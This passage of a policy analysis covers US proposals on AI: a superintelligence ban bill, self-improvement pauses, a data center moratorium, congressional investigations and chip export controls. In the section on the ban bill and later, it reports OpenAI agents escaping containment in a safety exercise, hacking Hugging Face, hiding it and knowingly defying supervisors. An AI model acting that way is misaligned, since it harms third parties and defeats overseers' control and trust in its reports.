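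The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want faster AI development. Those groups are unlikely to agree on a law, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular bill.

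KQED quotes Anthropic's website as saying that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". That view does not rebut the charge, since a company could hold it and still be trying to reach RSI first. In Anthropic's favor, Amodei publicly asked for a slowdown in September, and the company has drafted its own bill to regulate frontier models.

The dispute over the dropped commitments is about what a pause by one company would achieve. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors could continue, and the most advanced models might then come from companies that take fewer precautions. But if every company reasons this way, none stops. A legal pause would apply to all US developers at once, which is the best argument for having Congress impose one instead of relying on companies' promises.

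### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they had done and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

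The sponsors released the full bill on 23 September. It treats AI systems differently depending on their abilities:

- **Superintelligence:** The bill bans it permanently.
- **Systems with a "precursor" trait:** The bill also prohibits any system with one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence.
- **Other advanced AI:** Development stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

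The bill would therefore eventually require licenses for the systems it does not ban. The department would be Cabinet-level and have a board of expert advisers. The length of the pause would depend on how soon the government could create and staff the department, so a president who disliked the pause would have a reason to do so quickly.

Descriptions of the bill define superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe the full bill as covering systems that exceed human ability. A model about as good as a competent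 person at most office work would be illegal under the first definition but not the second.

An alternative definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on general ability. It covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The one-page summary adds that disempowerment includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

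Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called a ban a positive change for the foreseeable future. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

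Other critics object to stopping American companies without an agreement that also binds China. The bill would direct the government to seek international bans and to use tools such as export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect even without an agreement. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged this criticism. He also said that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the concern that a Chinese developer might continue while American companies paused.

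### Whether the bill would ban existing models

Del Schlangen makes the most detailed case against the bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), arguing that current models already have traits on the bill's list. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, even for use only inside a company. The traits include being able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, hacking past restrictions, deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and being able to modify the system's own functions.

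OpenAI's agents probably met two of the criteria in July, when they hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide it. The criterion about AI research is harder to apply. A lab's models might write 90% of the code it uses to train new models, while people still choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to start a training run. Leading labs already work in a broadly similar way.

The lab's models may not "greatly accelerate" research, even though they write nearly all the code. Suppose programming used to take 40% of the time on a project and the models do it ten times faster. Programming would then take 4% of the original time and the other work would still take 60%, so the project would take 64% as long as before, making research about 1.6 times faster. Even if programming took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times faster.

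METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great", but argues that a system can "automate" research without meeting any such threshold.

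Whether the imagined lab is breaking the law depends on how a court reads "the process". If a model must be able to do the whole process of AI research, the lab is probably safe, because people still make the main decisions. If automating any part of the process is enough, the lab is breaking the law, but so is anyone using old-fashioned software that automatically searches for good training settings. It is hard to believe Congress would intend that.

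The lab also couldn't solve the problem by going back to human-written code. The bill covers what a system can do, so a model that could automate research would remain illegal even if nobody used it for that purpose. The bill also prohibits possession, so it might apply to people who had only downloaded a capable open model.

The penalties make this uncertainty more serious because, as Reason points out, they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when they have already developed it. An engineer who suspected that a new model would be good at AI research might therefore risk prison by finishing it.

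The sponsors have partly conceded the objection. When they announced the full bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is close to the wording of two traits the bill prohibits. Casar responded to the wider worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible "medical breakthroughs". A specialized program for reading scans would probably be legal, but that would not exempt a general model that can also write training code.

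The one-page summary suggests another possible answer, that a company could sometimes fix an existing model and keep it. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, as well as the destruction of superintelligence. It might be possible to train a model not to resist shutdown, but a model that couldn't help with AI research would probably have to be much worse at programming and mathematics in general.

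Schlangen and the sponsors therefore broadly agree that the bill would cover some current systems, but they disagree about whether the government should ban a system for its capabilities before it causes harm. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument but does not show that every model with one of the six traits is dangerous enough to ban.

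### Narrower bills on self-improvement

Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and said it might attract Republican support. A shorter bill would avoid some fights, such as whether to create a Cabinet department.

Casar used the word "ban", but the rule he described is a pause because it would apply "until we have better control on the situation". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has a similar plan. His Human Control Over AI Act would add criminal penalties and prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

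Neither proposal solves the problem of definition yet. When the interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, which uses the term once and never defines it. If the skinny bill borrowed the clause on automating AI research, it would prohibit fewer kinds of systems but have the same problem with the imagined lab.

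That lab has not reached RSI under the usual definition, because people still direct its research. Deciding when it would qualify is difficult. A law could require a person to approve every training run, but a company could satisfy this with a manager who approves whatever the models propose. Prohibiting AI from writing any training code would be easier to check, but it would disrupt every leading lab.

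A better rule might require people to choose the research goals and understand each major change before it goes into a new model. Companies would need to record who made these decisions and give inspectors access to the records. Even then, models may produce more code than anyone can read. Human review would then become a formality, even though no single step clearly broke the law.

### The federal data center moratorium

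Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. The official text, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, the halt would also cover upgrades to AI data centers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is his House partner on the proposal.

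An ordinary safety law might not be enough to end the moratorium. According to Converge Digest, the conditions for lifting it include protecting workers' livelihoods and avoiding higher electricity prices and harm to local communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, which could discourage companies from building abroad instead.

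Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for strong federal rules. It would also pressure the industry to accept such rules, since companies could not expand until Congress passed them. The risk is that opponents of data centers would benefit from blocking the rules, because passing them would end the moratorium.

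A moratorium on data center construction is much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can see a building site and don't need to judge what a model can do. But it limits AI development only indirectly. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers and use AI to make their research more efficient.

Opposition to data centers also crosses party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, both oppose them, and Josh Hawley backed a national moratorium in November. The local ballot results give supporters some evidence of public opposition to data centers, but they have no similar evidence of public support for a ban on self-improving models.

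### Whether the protests influenced Congress

All of these proposals predate the protests, so the protests cannot have prompted them. Sanders introduced the data center bill nearly eight months earlier, and Casar called for a ban on RSI about two weeks earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Khanna's plan date from September. Sanders and Casar based their case on the Hugging Face breach and warnings from industry insiders.

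The only elected official Hendrix quotes from the New York rally is Kawas, a state senator, who has no vote in Congress. Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek, but he had held both positions since September. Members of Congress could still cite the protests when the new Congress considers these bills, as they could the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement.

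The protests drew a few dozen people in New York and about 100 in San Francisco, so they are almost no evidence of what most voters want. The arrests are also weak evidence, because they depended on a handful of people deciding to block a door. But the protests do show that some people care enough about AI to risk arrest, which polls rarely measure. They also show that groups formed to campaign on climate, housing or health care now see AI companies as opponents. These groups have members and experience lobbying politicians, which may matter more to Congress than the turnout on 19 November.

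## Investigations the new majority has announced

Democrats can start investigating AI companies in January even if they never pass an AI law, because a single committee can open an investigation. A bill must pass both chambers and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump's election-night message was "VETO", according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). The law firm thinks comprehensive legislation is unlikely and expects more hearings and requests for records instead.

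The AI inquiries will have to compete with other investigations for the committees' time. The priorities Democratic staff described to NPR begin with the Jeffrey Epstein files, public corruption and immigration enforcement (*Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, 2026). Jamie Raskin of Maryland, who is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has been meeting party leaders to divide the work among committees, so some of the AI inquiries may move to a different committee.

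### From a letter to contempt of Congress

Committees usually start by asking and turn to compulsion only if that fails.

| Step | Who decides | What backs it up | How to resist or delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter asking for information | Any member | Publicity, and the prospect of a subpoena | Ignore it or answer only in part |
| Request to preserve documents | Any member, often an incoming chair | Destroying records to obstruct an inquiry can be a crime | Dispute which records it covers |
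| Voluntary interview | Committee staff and the witness | Lying to Congress can be a crime | Decline, or limit the subjects |
| Transcribed interview | Usually the committee chair | The same, plus a word-for-word record | Decline, postpone or fail to recall |
| Subpoena | Usually the chair | The threat of contempt | Negotiate its scope, claim privilege or challenge its purpose |
| Contempt | A committee, then usually the full chamber | Prosecution, a lawsuit or detention | Count on prosecutors not to act, or fight in court |

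Democrats can already use the first two steps. Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in the new year, once the committees have organized and adopted their rules. It warns companies that their answers to informal letters will shape the later record. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Fallout* (2026) describes an earlier case in which companies handed over some documents, but Democratic investigators considered the response incomplete and obstructive. The investigators turned to subpoenas and later referred the matter to the Justice Department.

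Jensen Huang and Tim Teter of Nvidia each gave a transcribed interview in early December. These interviews take place in private, and a court reporter records every answer. *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that they are formally voluntary but that the requests almost always come from chairs running high-priority investigations. If a request fails, a House chair can order a deposition, where the witness must appear and testify under oath. Every standing House committee except Rules has this power, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (2023).

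Most committee rules let the chair issue subpoenas almost freely, although some committees require either the top minority member's agreement or a majority vote. Sullivan & Cromwell's *120th Congress* (2026) sets out three ways to punish or compel someone who refuses:

- **Criminal contempt:** The House or Senate refers the person to the Justice Department for prosecution. The department claims the right to decline. From 2008 to 2023 the House held ten people in criminal contempt and prosecutors sought to indict two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Contempt of Congress*.
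- **A civil lawsuit:** Congress asks a federal court to order the person to comply. This can take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. That delay is longer than a two-year Congress.
- **Inherent contempt:** A chamber detains the person on its own authority. Congress last did this in 1935.

Congress can enforce subpoenas more easily against private companies than against the administration. If Howard Lutnick defied a subpoena as commerce secretary, the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute him. A statute also lets the Senate sue private witnesses, but generally not federal officials acting in their official roles. In 2024, the Senate used both criminal and civil contempt against the hospital executive Ralph de la Torre, according to the Congressional Research Service's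 *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). Trump could pardon an executive for criminal contempt, but a pardon would not end a civil suit.

This difference will probably push investigators toward companies. King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here* predicts that Democrats will turn to the private sector when agencies refuse to hand over information. If the White House withheld its messages to Nvidia's board, for instance, a committee could ask the board for its copies.

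Contempt can also work without a court case. The Congressional Research Service (2023) studied two disputes with the executive branch in which early negotiations failed, and found that the necessary concessions came at about the time Congress threatened a contempt resolution.

### The administration's legal challenge

The administration began resisting investigations before Democrats could issue subpoenas. In November, the Justice Department wrote to leading Democrats and raised the possibility of prosecuting them for aggressive oversight of Trump and his aides (News From The States, *Democrats plan investigations of Trump*, 2026). Will Scharf, the White House counsel, warned Robert Garcia of California, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, that aggressive subpoenas "may cross the line into blatant criminality" (Hartmann, *Congress has a weapon against Trump he may have forgotten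 about*, 2026). The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would be a serious obstacle to any prosecution because it protects members of Congress for their legislative acts.

The department mainly argues that an investigation needs a "legitimate legislative purpose". The Supreme Court does require one, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* describes the requirement as generous. A committee may investigate anything on which Congress could legislate, even without a particular bill in mind. Courts generally do not examine members' motives. But Congress may not use subpoenas to try someone for a crime or merely to expose someone's private affairs.

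Inquiries into chip exports, AI safety and data centers should pass this test easily, since members have already proposed laws on all three. Questions about Huang's affair are permissible if they concern export controls or spying, but an inquiry into the affair for its own sake would be harder to defend. An investigation of Trump's personal investments would be harder still to defend, because courts apply the test more strictly to investigations involving the president.

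### What Democrats have promised

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises in their own words. The table combines statements from Hendrix and Jackson's tracker with earlier letters and pledges. A "commitment" here is a written promise to investigate a named target.

| Target | Lawmaker and expected role | Promise or demand | How firm |
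| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and Commerce | Hakeem Jeffries, House speaker | A "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of both | Commitment, with no committee named |
| Nvidia and Commerce | Chuck Schumer, candidate for Senate majority leader | To investigate wrongdoing by the administration and Nvidia's executives | Social media post |
| Nvidia and Commerce | Elizabeth Warren, chair of Senate Banking | Answers from Huang, other executives and the board on export controls | Written demand |
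| Nvidia and Commerce | Andy Kim, member of Senate Banking | Sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Social media post |
| AI companies | Frank Pallone, chair of House Energy and Commerce | To "rein in Big Tech" | General pledge |
| Data centers | Warren, with Senators Richard Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen | Answers on whether technology companies pass energy costs on to households | Inquiry by letter, since December 2025 |
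| White House ties | Garcia, chair of House Oversight | Answers about Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement | Written demand |
| White House ties | Warren | To learn which officials gave Nvidia's board "input" | Written demand |
| White House ties | Ron Wyden, chair of Senate Finance | "Subpoenas" | One-word post about oversight in general |

None of these statements includes a hearing date. The Nvidia promises are the most specific, but Republican chairs have already carried out part of them by questioning Huang and scheduling Lutnick's testimony. Most of what remains concerns the administration, including Bessent's testimony and which officials helped Huang get his job back. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, has also asked who those officials were, so Warren may get some Republican support. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, also wants Congress to find out who bought or sold shares before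 Nvidia announced the reinstatement, which trading records could show.

Promises about AI companies' safety failures are much vaguer. Pallone's pledge, reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), covers the whole technology industry and doesn't mention the summer's break-ins by AI models. His formal inquiry this year was into companies that use personal data to set prices. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has singled out OpenAI and Anthropic, but he wants a law requiring independent evaluations of their models, which is different from investigating past incidents. He has also led calls for transparency from the Federal Aviation Administration and wants the agency to pause a new AI tool for managing air traffic until it has done more testing.

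A useful safety inquiry would ask OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident records and compare them with what the companies told the government and the public. The companies could reasonably object to publishing details that would help hackers. Committees can take such evidence in private, but they control their own records and can release them, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they hand over will become public.

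Democrats also disagree about how hard to press the industry. Scott Peters, a moderate from California, called the discussion of AI so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". He could support hearings to establish how serious the incidents were and still oppose the bans some colleagues want.

The data center inquiry has a head start because the three senators sent their letters a year ago. As Banking chair, Warren can follow up with subpoenas if she can connect the subject to the committee's work. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations may be a more natural place for the inquiry. Its top Democrat is Blumenthal, of Connecticut, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny*. In the House, Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning a bill instead. Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December that he wants to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water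 use and secrecy.

Inquiries into the industry's ties to the White House could reach well beyond Nvidia. Morrison Foerster expects committees to examine corporate donations, government contracts and dealings with the Trump family's businesses. Huang's gift for the White House ballroom and Greg Brockman's gift to a Trump super PAC are obvious subjects. Both gifts may have been legal, so investigators would need evidence that the donor received something in return.

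### The proposal for a Senate AI committee

Senate Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a Select Committee on AI in a letter dated 19 November to Schumer and Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee before the election, on 29 September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

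The Senate can create a select committee by itself. Hickenlooper wants one with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology and put a "constant spotlight on AI", but he wrote only that senators "should consider" it.

Van Hollen replied with a different plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He would set up a bipartisan joint committee, which needs the House's agreement, and strengthen existing committees. He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for months, but did not endorse a new committee.

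Schumer had 16 public supporters on 23 November and Van Hollen had six, according to a tracker Giella cites. About 31 senators had not taken a clear position. Hickenlooper's letter therefore gave both candidates a reason to compete for votes with promises on AI.

The select committee would probably take some influence from existing committees, although Hickenlooper presents it as an addition to them. The Commerce Committee has the most to lose, since it could otherwise lead on AI governance, online safety and oversight of the Federal Trade Commission. Banking could lose the Nvidia investigation and oversight of chip exports. Judiciary has an interest in AI's effects on competition and civil rights, and Energy and Natural Resources has one in data centers' power use.

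How much the existing committees would lose depends on whether the new committee could write bills. If it could only investigate and make recommendations, they would keep control of their bills but compete with it for witnesses and attention. If it could also write bills, their chairs would have strong reasons to oppose it. A single committee would make it easier to see how chips, power and model safety are connected, but setting it up would take time, and the Banking Committee already has staff who know the Nvidia case.

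### Whether hearings lead to laws

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, fears that Democrats will hold hearings and then stop. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) points to 2018, when the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg testified in high-profile hearings, but Congress still has not passed a privacy law that addresses what happened.

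Haven sees the same pattern with AI. In 2023 Senate leaders held AI Insight Forums with executives and researchers, including Haven. The forums led to a 2024 "roadmap" from Schumer that mostly advised committees to consider various concerns. Haven blames the industry's money, its access to lawmakers and its warnings that regulation would harm the economy and national security.

The case for hearings is that Congress writes better laws when it knows what went wrong. For example, Huang testified that the smuggling happened several sales after Nvidia's own, so a law that required Nvidia to check only its direct buyers would probably miss much of it. Sworn answers also make it harder for a company to change its account when it lobbies against a bill.

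The social media record is more mixed than Haven suggests. TikTok's chief executive testified in March 2023, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a US ban. That law dealt with one company and a national security concern that both parties shared. Trump later repeatedly postponed enforcing it. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because of a dispute over whether it should override state laws.

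The hearings weren't the reason the privacy law failed, since lawmakers had a bill and still didn't pass it. But they let members of Congress show that they were doing something while the harder negotiations stalled. Based on this record, the Nvidia inquiry is more likely to lead to a law than a general inquiry into AI safety, because chip smuggling is a narrower problem that members of both parties already want to act on.

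Investigations can also lead to state lawsuits, even if Congress passes no law. Morrison Foerster expects state attorneys general to use committee reports as guides for their own cases. Democrats won those offices from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas, and a state attorney general can sue a company under state law without approval from Congress or Trump.

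## The bills to tighten AI chip export controls

Congress is closer to passing a law on chip exports than on any other part of AI policy. By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the NDAA: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Their sponsors had proposed them months before the Nvidia scandal.

The bills combine several tools, though news reports tend to describe them as a "chip ban". A sales ban forbids companies to export a class of chip to a country, so it stops buyers who order openly. Location verification checks where chips are after a sale, which helps against smuggling. Congressional review requires the government to notify Congress before approving a license, giving members time to object. Remote-access controls restrict who may use a chip over the internet, even if the chip never leaves an approved data center.

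### Which chips may lawfully go to China

Nvidia and its competitors need a license from the Commerce Department to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the department considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Sellers have to show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a company's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it sells in the United States.

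Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, are in practice off limits to China. Trump said on 29 November that he did not want China to have them, The Straits Times reports. But no statute forbids their sale, so the administration could allow it without asking Congress.

Many of the 880,000 less advanced chips that Commerce has approved for sale may never reach China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. Beijing has also put up its own barriers to American chips to help Chinese suppliers. Nvidia tells investors to expect no data center revenue from China.

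The administration tightened the rules for other countries on 16 November, during the scandal. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the changes by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies may not rent large quantities of chips they are forbidden to buy. The administration also restored Biden-era limits that stop Chinese front companies from hiring TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips.

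The license rule for Southeast Asia closes a large gap. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, when it had no customers and $5.7 million in cash. Its suppliers still needed no license to ship it chips, because it was nominally a Singaporean company.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate bill on 30 April with two more senators from each party. Brian Mast leads the House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2, according to Lawfare.

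The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would ban the sale of the most powerful chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and require a license for a wider group. It sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The ban starts at 21,000. Using the makers' published speeds for 8-bit operations, the main chips compare as follows:

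| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Total processing performance | Treatment under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | About 15,800 | License |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | About 20,900 | License |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | About 36,000 | Banned |

The ban therefore starts just above the chips that Commerce already allows. For chips that first go on the market after 1 January 2026, however, it starts at 4,800, so Nvidia couldn't design a new product for China that scored 20,900. The license requirement also covers chips with high memory bandwidth, which would include Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with modest processing power.

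The rules apply to any buyer that is located in one of these countries, has its headquarters there, or has an ultimate parent company there. A Chinese company's branch in Malaysia would therefore need a license too. BIS could not issue general licenses covering many sales at once. At least 30 days before approving a sale, it would have to send Congress the application and certify, among other things, that:

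- the buyer has not supported the country's military, intelligence or surveillance services, and will not
- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers
- the sale won't harm the US lead in total computing power

The bill would immediately cancel every existing license for these chips, including those for the 880,000. BIS would then have to refuse all applications until two weeks after the government sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so any delay by the Commerce Department would prolong the freeze.

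The bill would become part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and has no separate penalty clause. Under that act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the sale.

One provision would loosen the rules by letting American companies send chips to their own data centers in many other countries without a license, if they meet security standards, screen their customers and keep most of their computing power in the United States.

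### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

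Commerce would have one year to require every exported advanced chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The legal duty would fall on Commerce, but chipmakers and exporters would have to do the work, and those who refused would probably face the ordinary export penalties.

The requirement has become more flexible. An August 2025 draft required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), while the committee's 2026 text also accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce could choose audits alone, and that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Rehman wants inspections to be random, as they are for nuclear sites, and the committee's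 definition would not stop Commerce from requiring that.

Supporters also see tracking as a way to relax other rules. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), suggests that better detection could let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. If the government could check where chips were, it would have less reason to refuse a sale to Malaysia because a few buyers there might be smugglers.

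### Remote access and chipmaking machines

Export law deals mainly with moving goods, software and technology, so it has been unclear how far BIS can stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler of New York, would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. The House passed it in January 2026, but it is not one of the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the NDAA.

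The negotiators instead added a remote-access provision to the AI OVERWATCH Act. Dave McCormick backs the provision, which targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. It overlaps with the rental limits of 16 November, but a later administration could withdraw those limits, unlike a statute.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have forbidden these companies to service restricted machines already in China, but Faisal reports that negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. In July, Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global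 supply chains*).

### The chip provisions in the defense bill

The House and Senate each write their own NDAA. If both pass one, a conference committee can settle the differences. If only one chamber has passed its bill, the leaders of the two armed services committees usually negotiate a text informally. Other committees must agree to provisions on their subjects. For chip export controls, those committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Both chambers then vote on the same final text.

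By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In July, the AI OVERWATCH Act was in a manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators hoped to add to the Senate bill on the floor, though Senator Jim Banks announced that he had "secured" it in the NDAA. That same day, Democrats voted against starting debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the office republished.

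The table compares the amendments Mast and Huizenga offered to the House bill in June with the Senate package and the deal reported in December. Mast's text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the Senate column relies partly on *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

| Issue | House amendments, June | Senate package, July | Reported deal, December |
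| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell-class chips | Ban with no end date | Ban for 18 months | Ban for at least 18 months |
| Less advanced chips | License, 30 days' notice, and Congress may block a sale | License and certification to Congress | 30 days for Congress to block a license |
| Remote access | No general limit on renting chips | Commerce certifies that a sale won't enable unauthorized remote use | Language aimed at Chinese use of overseas data centers |
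| Tracking | A way to verify diversion within a year | Companies track chips abroad | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |

The press reported in July that the Senate had cut the ban from two years to 18 months, although the bill as introduced had no end date. The "two years" probably refers to a clause that would let BIS change the technical limits 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. If the NDAA became law this month, an 18-month ban would expire around June 2028, while Trump was still in office.

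Congress's power to block a license would be limited, because it would have to enact a joint resolution within 30 days and the president could veto it. FDD Action (2026) compares the process to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all of them. The notice period may matter more than the vote, because the administration would have to name the buyer and defend the sale to Congress before approving it.

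Tim Scott, whose committee had to agree to the measures, was the last lawmaker whose approval leaders needed. He had not publicly supported the measures before 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had signaled support "for the first time". He signed off shortly before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing. As of 6 December, the chip provisions had not become law.

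The scandal did not produce these bills. The House committee took up the Chip Security Act in March, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes the indictment as giving the effort new urgency. All three bills were in the Senate package by July.

But the scandal may have removed the obstacles that stopped a similar bill last year. The GAIN AI Act, also by Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate as part of the 2025 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. By 24 November this year, many Republicans were signaling support for tighter export rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip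 Export Controls* (2026). At the December hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and was now claiming to support it.

### Following one shipment

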